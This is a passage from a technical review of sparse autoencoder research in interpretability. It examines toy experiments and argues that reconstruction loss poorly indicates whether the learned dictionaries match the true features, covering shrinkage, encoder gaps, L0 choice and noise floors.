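The dictionary closely matched the true features for penalty coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3. The match was also close when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary, though the score fell slowly as the dictionary grew. The three researchers hadn't been sure this would work, because they thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well with directions that had little to do with the true features.

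Unlike the recovery score, the reconstruction loss stayed roughly constant over a wide range of penalty coefficients, then jumped as the coefficient rose further. When the coefficient was too small, the loss was low but the dictionary was poor. Conjecture therefore warned that the reconstruction loss can't show whether an SAE has found the true features.

At the default dictionary size, a dictionary containing none of the true features could reach zero loss. The hand-built SAE with two latents per coordinate reconstructs everything exactly, and in 256 dimensions it needs 512 latents, which is the number available here. Only the penalty discouraged this solution, since it needs up to 256 active latents where the true features need about five. There is no reason to think training found it, but a weak penalty did not rule out this solution or the many others like it.

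The shape of the loss curve was more useful than its height. As the penalty coefficient rose, the loss and the total of the latents' values each had a flat stretch, and recovery was good where the two stretches overlapped. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge hoped to choose settings for real networks using this overlap, the appearance of latents that never fire, and agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. But the plots for a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters looked too different from the toy ones to be conclusive, and agreement between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded a score of about 0.4. Sharkey later said he strongly suspected that the language model results were undertrained.

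In *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of follow-up slides from early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made the toy data harder. They kept 512 true features but used eight times as many features as dimensions and replaced the exponential fall in firing rates with a power law. They again mapped where training recovered the features and marked the method based on the two flat stretches as deprecated.

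### How much of that loss the penalty explains

The loss function in the 2022 experiment averages both terms, so its penalty coefficient isn't directly comparable with the $\lambda$ used so far. With $h$ dimensions, $J$ latents, dictionary $D$ and code $c$, it is

$$L = \frac{1}{h}\lVert x - Dc \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\alpha}{J}\lVert c \rVert_1.$$

Multiplying by $h$ gives the usual form, with $\lambda = \alpha h / J$. For 256 dimensions and 512 latents, $\lambda$ is $\alpha/2$. When the active features are nearly orthogonal, shrinkage lowers each active latent by $\lambda/2$, which is $\alpha/4$ here. Five random directions in 256 dimensions are close enough to orthogonal for this estimate, since the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.06.

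| Penalty coefficient $\alpha$ | Amount each active latent loses | Share of the variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.0075 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 1.6% |

The last column shows the squared error relative to the average squared length of a data point, which is about 5/3. It also accounts for features so weak that the penalty sets them to zero, which add only their own squared strength to the error. Across the range where the features were recovered, the penalty made some loss unavoidable, but that loss was less than 2% of the variance.

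The formula also explains Conjecture's odd finding that larger dictionaries needed larger penalty coefficients. With eight times as many latents, $\lambda$ is $\alpha/16$, so the coefficient $\alpha$ has to be eight times larger to penalize each latent as strongly. Sharkey later called dividing by the dictionary size "pretty silly".

However, shrinkage alone doesn't explain the flat stretch in the loss. The squared error from shrinkage grows roughly with the square of the penalty coefficient, so it should rise almost a hundredfold as the coefficient goes from 0.03 to 0.3. When the penalty is weak, most of the loss must come from something that depends much less on the penalty, and the encoder is the obvious candidate.

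Suppose each latent took the dot product of the activation with its own direction. The squared cosine between two random directions in $M$ dimensions averages $1/M$. With about $K$ other features active, interference adds an error of roughly $K/M$ times the latent's mean square to each active latent. Here that is 5/256, or 2%. Adding the two errors gives about 2% at a coefficient of 0.03 and 3.6% at 0.3, which would look nearly flat on the logarithmic scale of the original plots. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, because a trained encoder isn't a plain dot product and also has to keep about 500 other latents inactive.

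### Replications, and a report of perfect reconstruction

In 2023 another group replicated the toy experiment and released their own code, because the original code was proprietary. Their maps of feature recovery, inactive latents and agreement between dictionaries resembled the originals. At least two other researchers replicated the work. There is therefore good evidence that the method can recover features from this kind of data. The 2023 group did not compare their reconstruction loss with the original.

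A researcher on that replication later said on a forum that some settings had reconstructed the toy data perfectly. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty can't do this exactly, because shrinkage leaves some error at any positive coefficient. The comment may have meant that the error was too small to notice, which would fit the estimates above, or that the dictionary matched the true features almost perfectly. We can't tell which from any published loss figure.

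The 2022 toy experiment did have a non-zero loss, but that doesn't show that an SAE with the right features must leave a noticeable part of the data unexplained. L1 training makes the loss non-zero whatever the dictionary contains, and the loss here was probably a few percent of the variance. The results at weak penalties are better evidence against using loss to test whether an SAE has found the right features, since the loss there was low and the features were wrong.

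### Measuring the encoder gap

The encoder's share of the loss can be much larger than 2%. An experimenter can measure it by holding the dictionary fixed, replacing the encoder's codes with codes found by a search for each input, and seeing how much the loss falls.

O'Neill and colleagues tested feature recovery on small artificial problems to accompany their proof that a one-pass encoder must get some sparse inputs wrong. Their standard setting had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly three active. They scored codes by their correlation with the true feature strengths. When they gave the methods the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the ordinary one, and a search starting from the SAE's code scored highest. When the methods had to learn the dictionary too, sparse coding, which searches for each code during training, beat the SAE by more than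 10% on codes and about 10% on the dictionary. The gap grew in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active.

At a given L0, sparse coding had only slightly lower reconstruction error than the SAE, but its codes were clearly better. Its codes may have been better partly because they could include negative values. The true strengths came from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative, and an encoder that ends in ReLU can't output a negative number.

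O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries of 16,896 latents. The ordinary SAE left a normalised squared error of 6.1% with about 36 latents active. The encoder with a hidden layer was more accurate and sparser, with about 31 active, but most of the error remained, at 5.5%. A sparse coding method left 7.0% with only about 19 latents above a small threshold, though O'Neill and colleagues said they hadn't optimised it for this scale.

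### The same dictionary with better codes

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in much larger toy data. Their easiest setting has 3,072 random features in 768 dimensions and no noise. All features are equally likely to fire, with an average of 60 active at once, and feature strengths cluster around 1. They trained each method for five epochs on a million data points to reduce the chance that failures came from too little training.

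They scored dictionaries by pairing each learned direction with a different true feature and averaging the cosines. This is stricter than the mean max cosine similarity, because no latent can count twice. They then kept each trained dictionary fixed and recomputed the codes with 50 steps of FISTA, a standard search method for sparse codes. Each step moves the code to reduce the reconstruction error, subtracts a small amount from every latent because of the L1 penalty, and sets negative values to zero.

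| SAE type | True features | Match to true directions | Explained variance, encoder's codes | Explained variance, recomputed codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.659 | 0.885 |
| ReLU with L1 | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.633 | 0.872 |
| ReLU with L1 | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.434 | 0.585 |
| ReLU with L1 | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.268 | 0.249 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.812 | 0.920 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.646 | 0.699 |
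| TopK | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.400 | 0.423 |

The first row shows much more clearly than the 2022 experiment that loss can remain when the features are correct. The ReLU SAE had found almost exactly the right directions but left 34% of the variance unexplained, so anyone judging it by its loss would have called it a failure. Computing new codes with the same dictionary cut the unexplained variance to 11.5%, which means about two thirds of the loss came from the original codes. It also raised the correlation between the codes and the true strengths from 0.833 to 0.975.

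For this SAE, some of the gain could come from a weaker penalty during the search. The TopK result doesn't have this problem, because TopK training has no L1 penalty and both sets of codes had exactly 60 active latents. Recomputing the codes still reduced the unexplained variance from 18.8% to 8.0%.

Part of that last 8.0% comes from imprecise directions. A direction with a cosine of 0.982 to the true one misses about 3.6% of the feature's squared strength, even when the latent takes its best possible value. The number of active features also varies by about eight either side of 60, so a limit of exactly 60 latents leaves some out, which adds perhaps another 2%. For the ReLU SAE, imprecise directions explain a similar 3.4%, and much of the rest is probably shrinkage, since FISTA keeps the penalty.

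Crowding is probably the main reason the loss is so much larger than in the 2022 experiment. By the same rough formula, $K/M$, interference was about 2% in 2022 and is 60/768, or 7.8%, here. A one-pass encoder must also raise its thresholds to keep thousands of inactive latents from responding to the interference, which makes it miss or understate some of the active ones. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that the correct L0 for a layer of Gemma-2-2b is 200 to 250, the ratio for that model is about 9% to 11%. On this measure, the newer toy data is closer to real language models than the older data is.

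Recomputing the codes helped little when the dictionary was bad. With 12,288 features, the TopK dictionary had a match of 0.181, barely above the roughly 0.14 expected from random directions, and new codes raised explained variance by only 0.023. In the corresponding ReLU row, the new codes were slightly worse than the old ones, though they also used fewer latents. The part of the loss that a search for better codes can remove seems to be a better guide to the dictionary's quality than the total loss, at least in data like this.

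### Training without an encoder

Each update to an SAE's dictionary depends on the current codes, so poor codes can spoil the learned directions as well as the reconstruction. Repairing the codes after training would not correct those directions. Choi and colleagues therefore removed the encoder from training in their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL).

For each batch of activations, ConSDL first uses FISTA with the current dictionary to search for the codes that minimise the usual sum of squared error and L1 penalty. It then keeps the same active latents and refits their values without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage. Finally, it holds the codes fixed and updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. To prevent duplicates, an extra loss term pushes apart latents that fire on the same input and point in very similar directions.

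In the setting with 3,072 equally frequent features, ConSDL explained 1.00 of the variance, matched the true directions with a score of 1.00 and used 61 latents on average, all to the precision reported. So none of the ReLU SAE's 34% loss was needed to recover the right features. When the data is an exact sparse sum, a method with good codes and no shrinkage can find the right dictionary and bring the loss almost to zero at the right L0. This is the best experimental support for expecting the loss to approach zero as training methods improve.

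Choi and colleagues repeated the test in 16 settings, combining four numbers of features, from 3,072 to 12,288, with four levels of inequality in how often features fire. At the most unequal level, a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. ConSDL's match to the true directions ranged from 0.92 to 1.00, and its explained variance from 0.82 to 1.00. The six SAE variants they compared it with did well in some of the easier settings and badly in the harder ones. With 12,288 features and the most unequal frequencies, the best of the six reached a match of 0.36.

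Even for ConSDL, the loss did not closely track the quality of the dictionary. With 12,288 equally frequent features, ConSDL explained 0.82 of the variance, its lowest result, but had a match of 0.98. With 3,072 features and the most unequal frequencies, it explained 0.98 of the variance but had a slightly worse match of 0.94. There it also used 103 latents on average, although at most 60 true features were active, so some of the low loss came from using too many latents.

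The data probably doesn't force the 18% loss left over in the first case. By the compressed sensing rule of thumb, $K\log(N/K)$, recovering 60 active features out of 12,288 takes about 320 dimensions, and 768 are available. Learned directions with a cosine of 0.98 to the true ones would account for about 4 of the 18 percentage points. The rest must come from the codes, perhaps because the search stopped early or picked the wrong set of latents. A longer search with the dictionary fixed would test this.

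Loss is even less reliable for comparing methods. With 9,216 equally frequent features, the ReLU SAE explained 0.44 of the variance and BatchTopK explained 0.45, but their dictionaries matched the true directions at 0.78 and 0.22, respectively. Choosing by loss would have favored BatchTopK, which had learned almost nothing about the true features.

ConSDL did not bring the loss near zero on real activations. Choi and colleagues trained it on two image models and two small language models, with three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity, and found that it reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. On the image model CLIP, it explained 90% to 96% of the variance, compared with 93% to 96% for TopK. ConSDL's advantage was reproducibility. Its dictionaries from different random starting points had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for TopK.

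Removing shrinkage did help on one of the language models, Pythia-160M. Without the refitting step, a version of ConSDL explained 69% of the variance, and most of its 12,288 latents never fired. With refitting, at a similar L0, it explained 92% and no latents were dead. But an error of several percent remains after ConSDL has dealt with both shrinkage and the one-pass encoder. Choi and colleagues chose the penalty for reproducible dictionaries rather than low loss, so a different penalty might reduce the error somewhat. They suggest that real activations may contain more concepts than their toy data, with more unequal frequencies, or may not be sparse sums of fixed directions at all.

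## Toy experiments that reach low loss with the wrong features

On the easiest toy data, ConSDL found the right features and brought the loss almost to zero in the same run. But a low loss often isn't a good sign. In several toy experiments, the loss is low, or respectable by the standards of language models, even though the dictionary contains few or none of the true features.

SAEs in toy experiments can reach low loss with the wrong features for different reasons. Some activate far more latents per input than there are active features, which lets almost any dictionary reconstruct the input well. Others keep L0 at or below the true number of active features, and the wrong directions still reconstruct the input as well as the right ones or better.

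### Nearly perfect reconstruction from dense codes

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports the lowest losses. The data had 256 random features in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at once and strengths between 1 and 2. In most settings, some features came in nested pairs, like "dog" and "pet". Theory for a single such pair predicts that the best dictionary merges the two, and Plascencia wanted to map where L1-trained SAEs merge features and where they recover them.

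Plascencia trained 200 SAEs across ten settings and counted a dictionary as correct if every true feature had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. No SAE learned a correct dictionary, and no latent met the definition of a merged pair. A true feature had a matching latent in 215 of 51,200 cases. The median feature's closest latent had a cosine of 0.47 to 0.73 with it, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.34 for random directions.

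The reconstruction was still nearly perfect, with an error of at most about 0.1% of the average squared length of a data point.

The codes explain how. Their density, the fraction of latents active on an input, was 10 to 28 times the true density. With 256 latents, between 75 and 123 were active on average. The ratio of 10 comes from SAEs with 512 latents and flatters them, because it compares fractions. By count, they used about 120 latents where six features were active, which is 20 times too many. (Plascencia counted any value above one hundred-millionth as active, so some of these latents may have contributed almost nothing.)

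In every setting, the average input activated more latents than the space has dimensions. The hand-built SAE with two latents per coordinate would need at most 64 active latents. The trained SAEs reached low loss with the wrong features in a similar but less orderly way.

In the setting with the best-aligned dictionaries, Plascencia doubled the number of updates from 200,000 to 400,000, but the median cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. Switching from the whole data set at each update to small random batches, the usual practice, led to the same plateau much faster. This made it practical to train another 3,300 SAEs over a wider range of settings. None recovered the dictionary, although a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to do so.

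The penalty may have been too weak. In Plascencia's loss, it subtracts between 0.0001 and 0.01 from each active latent, which is less than 0.7% of the average feature strength. The penalties that recovered the features in Conjecture's 2022 experiment subtracted about 1.5% to 15%. But alignment in Plascencia's experiment peaked at the second-strongest penalty and fell at the strongest, where the codes also became denser, so raising the penalty further might not have been enough.

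Either way, these SAEs show little about what a low loss means at the right sparsity, because they never came near it.

### A lower loss than the correct dictionary

When too few latents are active, a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this in training and in Theorems F.1 and F.2.

Their smallest experiment is the clearest because it starts the SAE at the correct solution, which rules out the possibility that training simply failed to find it. The experiment has five orthogonal features, each active 40% of the time, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature tends to fire together with each of the other four. When they trained the SAE with its L0 restricted to 1.8, only 10% below the true value, it moved away from the correct solution. The four other latents each took on some of the first feature's direction and none of one another's.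 Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents bore almost no resemblance to the features.

The larger experiment used 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. The most frequent feature fired on about a third of inputs and the rarest on 5%, and a random correlation matrix determined how their firings were correlated. The SAEs were BatchTopK with 50 latents, so their width matched the number of features and their L0 could be set to the true value. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature. With an L0 of 18, it learned many features but blended others, and with an L0 of 5, every latent was a blend of features.

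Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built the correct SAE by hand, restricted it to the same L0 of 5, and compared it with the trained SAE on 100,000 fresh inputs. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, lower than the correct SAE's 4.88.

The correct SAE's larger error comes entirely from the features it omits, not from wrong directions. An average input has 11 active features, and this SAE keeps the five strongest. The six it drops have squared strengths of about 0.8 each, which add up to about 4.8. The trained SAE reduced the error by 44% because one blended latent can represent several features that tend to fire together.

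The downside of the 44% is that those latents would be harder for a person to interpret. The autoencoder also mixes negatively correlated features, with a negative sign, and most pairs of topics in language are negatively correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the hypothetical example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative Harry Potter component.

### Why the usual plots would reject the correct SAE

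Researchers normally compare kinds of SAE by training each at several values of L0 and plotting the error against L0. They judge the kind with the lowest curve to be best. Cunningham, Gao, Rajamanoharan and their colleagues all evaluated SAEs this way. This method treats L0 as a matter of preference, with the researcher deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller value.

In the toy data with 50 features, the trained SAEs have lower reconstruction error than the correct SAE at every L0 under 11. This is true even at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents look nothing like the features. A training method that always returned the true features would therefore look worse than existing methods on a plot over this range.

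The argument applies only when L0 is below the true value. At an L0 of 11, the trained SAE matches the correct one and the plot isn't misleading. How much the argument matters for language models therefore depends on their true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, well under their estimate of the true L0 for Gemma-2-2b. If that estimate is right, most published comparisons fall in the range where the ranking can't be trusted.

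### Estimating the right L0 from the decoder

Their estimate of L0 does not use the loss at all. It uses the average overlap between the latents' directions:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

where $h$ is the number of latents. Suppose the true features are orthogonal and several latents have each absorbed some of one common feature, with latent $i$ containing an amount $\gamma_i$. The cosine between latents $i$ and $j$ is then $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ instead of zero. Mixing makes directions more alike, so the L0 with the least mixing should have the lowest score. To use the score, a researcher trains SAEs at many values of L0 and looks for the minimum.

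In the toy data, the minimum fell at the true L0 of 11. It stayed near 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forced the features to overlap. For SAEs with 25 latents, the minimum fell near 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. The right L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as on the data.

The results were less clear in language models. On Llama-3.2-1b, a small Meta model, the score had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, it was nearly flat over a wide range, except for a sharp rise at low L0. In both models, the L0 just before that rise was near 200 and coincided with the best results on sparse probing, a test of how well a few latents can predict a labelled concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the score alongside other tests, mainly to rule out an L0 that is far too low.

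That caution seems right, because a low score is no evidence that the directions are correct. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so they would also get a low score. The score is useful only for comparing SAEs that were trained the same way except for L0. Using it also means assuming that true features with related meanings don't overlap much, and in a language model they may well overlap.

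JumpReLU SAEs, whose L0 depends on a sparsity penalty, settled near the correct L0 of 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. The L0 at the start of training also mattered. An SAE found the right features when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered its L0 from 20 to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11, even though the final L0 was correct.

### The right L0 and still the wrong features

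In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave SAEs the correct width and L0 from the start and trained them on harder data, with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions. They point out that earlier toy studies had only about two features per dimension, while SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. The features in their data fire independently, so the SAE has no correlations to exploit, and an average of 20 are active at once.

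They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, each with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each dictionary to reconstruct the data on its own.

When all features were equally likely to fire, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

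In a second version, the features' firing rates ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

The tie at 71% is more striking when features are weighted by how often they fire. With these firing rates, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. If each SAE recovered the features in order of frequency, TopK had the right direction for almost all firings and the other three lacked it for almost half, yet the loss did not reflect this difference.

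Twenty latents can fit this well with the wrong directions partly because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space fairly thoroughly. For any target, the closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 0.35 with it, so a single latent can remove about 12% of the squared length. If 20 latents in turn could each remove 12% of what was left, only 8% would remain. Later latents do somewhat worse, and a one-pass encoder can't choose latents one after another. But a dictionary could still comfortably reach 71% without containing any true feature. Korznikov and colleagues also got substantial reconstruction on language models with fixed random directions.

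TopK's success is harder to explain. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions than BatchTopK's average over a batch. The theory of the loss would have predicted the opposite ranking, because the number of active features varies between inputs, by about 4.5 either side of 20, and this variation favors tilted latents only under TopK. The result doesn't contradict the theory, since latents with a small tilt would still pass a threshold of 0.8. But the location of the lowest loss evidently did not determine which dictionary training found.

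TopK is not reliably better either. In Choi and colleagues' toy data with 9,216 equally frequent features, the ReLU SAE's dictionary was far closer to the true features than the TopK SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's advantage in their own experiment as an artefact of simplified data, though it persisted when they ran the same four kinds of SAE on *SynthSAEBench*, a larger synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

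### Loss that settles before the dictionary does

Training may also be unfinished when the loss stops falling. In Liu's study of an arithmetic transformer, the loss levelled off at about epoch 20, when dictionaries trained from different starting points were still no more alike than random ones. Nearly all of their eventual agreement developed after that.

Liu found the same delay in three Pythia language models. On the largest, narrow and wide dictionaries had seemed to differ in reproducibility, but with enough training all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that reconstruction can look converged while the similarity between dictionaries is still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised that similarity, but agreement about when latents fire improved more slowly.

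This evidence is weaker than the toy experiments, because agreement between runs doesn't show that the features are correct. There is some reason to take it seriously, because agreement between runs correlated strongly (0.90) with recovery of the true directions across Choi and colleagues' 16 synthetic settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers report agreement between runs as a standard measure alongside reconstruction.

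Several SAEs could still agree closely on the same wrong dictionary. If L0 is too low, correlations in the data determine which features get blended, and those correlations are the same in every run. This problem could not appear in Choi and colleagues' data, because its features fire independently. Agreement can also come from the training procedure. When Liu reset latents that had stopped firing, a common remedy, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without the resets.

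### Why other toy experiments succeeded

The table compares these failures with experiments in which ordinary SAEs recovered nearly all the features. Its fourth column applies the compressed sensing rule of thumb, $K \log(N/K)$.

| Experiment | True features and dimensions | Features active | Dimensions needed | Latents active | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | 512 in 256 | 5 | 23 | Set by L1 penalty | Nearly all |
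| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 50 in 100 | 11 | 17 | 11 | All |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 50 in 100 | 11 | 17 | 5 | None cleanly |
| Choi and colleagues, ReLU | 3,072 in 768 | 60 | 236 | 67 | Nearly all |
| Plascencia | 256 in 64 | 4 to 8 | 28 or fewer | 75 to 123 | Under 4% |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal rates, TopK | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 102 | 20 | 99.9% |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal rates, BatchTopK | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 102 | 20 | 0.1% |
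| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal rates, TopK | 3,200 in 100 | 20 | 102 | 20 | 43% |

The number of features per dimension does not fully explain whether an SAE learns the right features. Plascencia's data and Choi and colleagues' easiest data both have four features per dimension, and both experiments used an L1 penalty. The difference that stands out is the density of the codes. Choi and colleagues' SAE had 67 active latents where 60 features were active, and it learned nearly the whole dictionary. Plascencia's codes were at least ten times too dense, and the dictionary was mostly wrong. Plascencia suggests several other possible reasons for the contrast with successful toy studies: relatively many active features for the size of the space, a plain L1 SAE without the usual aids for inactive latents, and a strict definition of recovery. The definition can't be the main reason, since a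 median cosine of 0.73 or less would fail most definitions.

Korznikov and colleagues' data is harder in a different way, because by the rule of thumb it needs 102 dimensions and has only 100. Even a good search would be near its limit. TopK recovered nearly all the features, so recovery was possible, but a small change in how the SAE selected its latents left almost none recovered.

Unequal firing rates are a separate obstacle to recovering the right features. TopK's recovery fell from 99.9% to 43% when some features became rare, even though the width, L0 and dimensions stayed the same. Conjecture's data also had unequal firing rates, but it had only 512 features and plenty of spare dimensions.

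Cui and colleagues' theory says that SAEs fully recover features only when those features are extremely sparse. This fits the failures but doesn't distinguish them from the successes. Choi and colleagues' ReLU SAE still learned the feature directions with 60 features active at once, although it got the codes wrong, as Cui and colleagues' result would suggest.

### Would better training restore the link?

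Someone who expects the loss to fall to zero can reply that all these SAEs were badly set up or badly trained, and that with the right L0 and a good enough optimiser, an SAE with low loss would also learn the correct features.

The reply is correct about L0 for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, since the conflict between loss and recovery disappears at an L0 of 11. But a better optimiser would not help the SAEs held at an L0 of 5, and might make them worse, because the blended dictionary has a lower loss than the correct one. This is why the SAE that started with the correct dictionary moved away from it during training.

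The reply is plausible but untested for Plascencia's data. By the rule of thumb, recovery needs fewer than half of the 64 dimensions, so nothing in the data seems to rule it out. Training a TopK SAE with eight active latents on the data would take little compute, and Plascencia lists other kinds of SAE among the next steps.

Korznikov and colleagues' results are the main problem for the part of the reply about L0, because three kinds of SAE failed even with exactly the right width and L0 target. Poor optimisation could still explain the failures, and ConSDL supports that explanation. It uses a different encoder and recovered most features in all 16 of Choi and colleagues' settings. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* also links the shared one-pass encoder to several familiar faults, including latents that never fire and latents that fire on almost everything. If the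 encoder is the cause, training an ordinary SAE for longer won't remove these faults.

In support of the reply, an SAE that explains 71% of the variance has not reached a low loss in absolute terms. The uniqueness theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg concerns exact reconstruction at the true sparsity, and none of the SAEs that failed at the right L0 came close to that. On noiseless data, a loss very close to zero at the true L0 would still be strong evidence that the dictionary is correct. The toy experiments show that the loss is an unreliable guide at the values SAEs usually reach, and when L0 is wrong.

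When features are rare, an SAE can omit many of them and still have a reconstruction loss close to zero. In Korznikov and colleagues' data with unequal feature frequencies, an SAE could reconstruct the most frequent 43% of features perfectly, omit all the others, and leave about 1.4% of the variance unexplained. Omitting the rarest feature, which fires about once in 300,000 inputs, would raise the unexplained share by less than one part in a million.

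## Recovering features from noisy data

The main toy experiments so far used activations that were exact sums of true features, so a correct dictionary with good enough codes could in principle bring the loss to zero. If the activations also contain random noise, a correct dictionary must leave some loss, which can be large even when the features are easy to find.

### Random noise, interference and added noise

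Papers on SAEs use the word "noise" for three different things.

Random noise is variation in the data that no true feature produces. It differs from one input to the next, so no dictionary can contain it in advance.

Some papers use "superposition noise" to mean interference, the overlap between true features. Anyone who knew the active features and their strengths could calculate the effect of this interference exactly, so it isn't random.

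Added noise is random variation that researchers mix into an SAE's inputs during training. The SAE still has to reproduce the clean originals.

### The floor under the loss

Suppose each activation is $x = D_S a + \varepsilon$. The columns of $D_S$ are the directions of the $k$ active true features, $a$ contains their strengths, and $\varepsilon$ adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the $d$ dimensions. Suppose also that the code uses the right $k$ latents and sets their values by least squares, which gives the lowest error those latents allow.

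Least squares projects the activation onto the $k$-dimensional space that the active directions span. The signal already lies in that space, so the projection $P$ leaves it unchanged. Only the noise outside the space remains as error:

$$x - \hat{x} = (I - P)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \sigma^2 (d - k).$$

Interference leaves this floor unchanged as long as the active directions are linearly independent, but it makes the code less accurate. For two features whose directions have cosine $c$, the total expected squared error of the two strengths is $2\sigma^2/(1-c^2)$, which grows as the directions approach each other.

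With $d = 256$, $k = 5$ and strengths uniform between 0 and 1, as in Conjecture's toy data, the signal has an average squared length of about $5/3$, or 1.67. Noise with $\sigma^2 = 0.001$ adds $256 \times 0.001 = 0.256$. The correct dictionary leaves a reconstruction error of $251 \times 0.001 = 0.251$, which is 13% of the data's total average squared length.

Yet this noise barely hides the features. Its standard deviation along any single direction is only 0.032, while the average strength of an active feature is 0.5. The noise totals 13% because it is spread over 256 dimensions. Only features firing below about 0.1 are hard to tell from noise, because that is the typical dot product between the noise and the best-matching of the roughly 500 inactive latents. Leaving out all firings below 0.1 would add less than 0.002 to the loss.

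### What a lower loss would mean

The five correct latents already account for the whole signal, so an SAE can get its reconstruction loss below 0.251 on this data only by reconstructing some of the noise.

Surplus latents make it easy to fit the noise. A surplus latent chosen without regard to the noise would remove about $\sigma^2$, or 0.001, from the loss. But the code can use whichever of the roughly 500 surplus latents best fits each input, and that one removes about nine times as much. The table's rows with surplus latents are estimates that assume random surplus directions and a least-squares fit.

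| Reconstruction | Loss on the noisy data | Squared error from the clean signal |
|---|---|---|
| Five correct latents | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| One surplus latent as well | 0.242 | 0.014 |
| Twenty surplus latents as well | About 0.18 | About 0.08 |
| Exact copy of the data | 0 | 0.256 |

The last two columns always add up to 0.256, because any noise missing from the residual is in the reconstruction. Measured against the clean signal, an SAE with zero loss would have about fifty times the squared error of the correct one.

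An SAE can have the same fault even when its loss is above the floor. It can miss some true features and fit noise with other latents, and the two errors can combine to give any loss. Using the floor also requires knowing $\sigma^2$, which the experimenter sets in toy data but nobody has established for a language model.

### Why held-out data do not settle it

A commenter on Conjecture's 2022 report asked whether its language model losses came from training data or test data. The commenter expected activations to be noisy and warned that an SAE could use many sparse features to overfit the noise unless it was trained on very many data points relative to its parameters. One of the researchers replied that these were training losses and agreed that noise might be a problem. Conjecture had already listed irreducible noise as a possible reason why no latents died even in its largest dictionaries.

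Testing on held-out data would reveal one form of overfitting, in which the dictionary memorises its training points. With one latent per data point, an SAE could store the direction of each point, noise included, and reconstruct it with a single active latent, but it would reconstruct new data much less accurately. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that ideal L1 dictionary learning, with no encoder to limit the codes, tends towards this solution as dictionaries widen. The latents divide the data more and more finely until each ray from the origin that contains data has its own latent, and random noise puts almost every data point on a separate ray. The proof requires about half as many latents as the square of the number of data points, which is far more than any real SAE has.

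The surplus latents in the table overfit in a different way, which testing on held-out data can't detect. Their directions are random, so they contain nothing memorised from a training set. The code fits the noise in each input separately, including inputs that weren't used in training.

Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding Data Helps*, prove that a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the true one even with the correct number of active latents, infinite data and a perfect search for codes. Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that a dictionary $A$ of $p$ true features satisfies the restricted isometry property and that there is Gaussian noise in every dimension. Under these conditions, some sufficiently large dictionary $B$ has a lower expected loss than $A$, by at least order $k\sigma^2$.

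The construction fills $B$ with blends of pairs of true features, so any combination of $2k$ true directions is close to a combination of only $k$ latents. The correct dictionary uses all $k$ of its active latents for the signal, whereas $B$ can cover the same $k$ features and still fit noise with the equivalent of $k$ more directions. A stronger signal does not prevent this, although $B$ may have to be larger.

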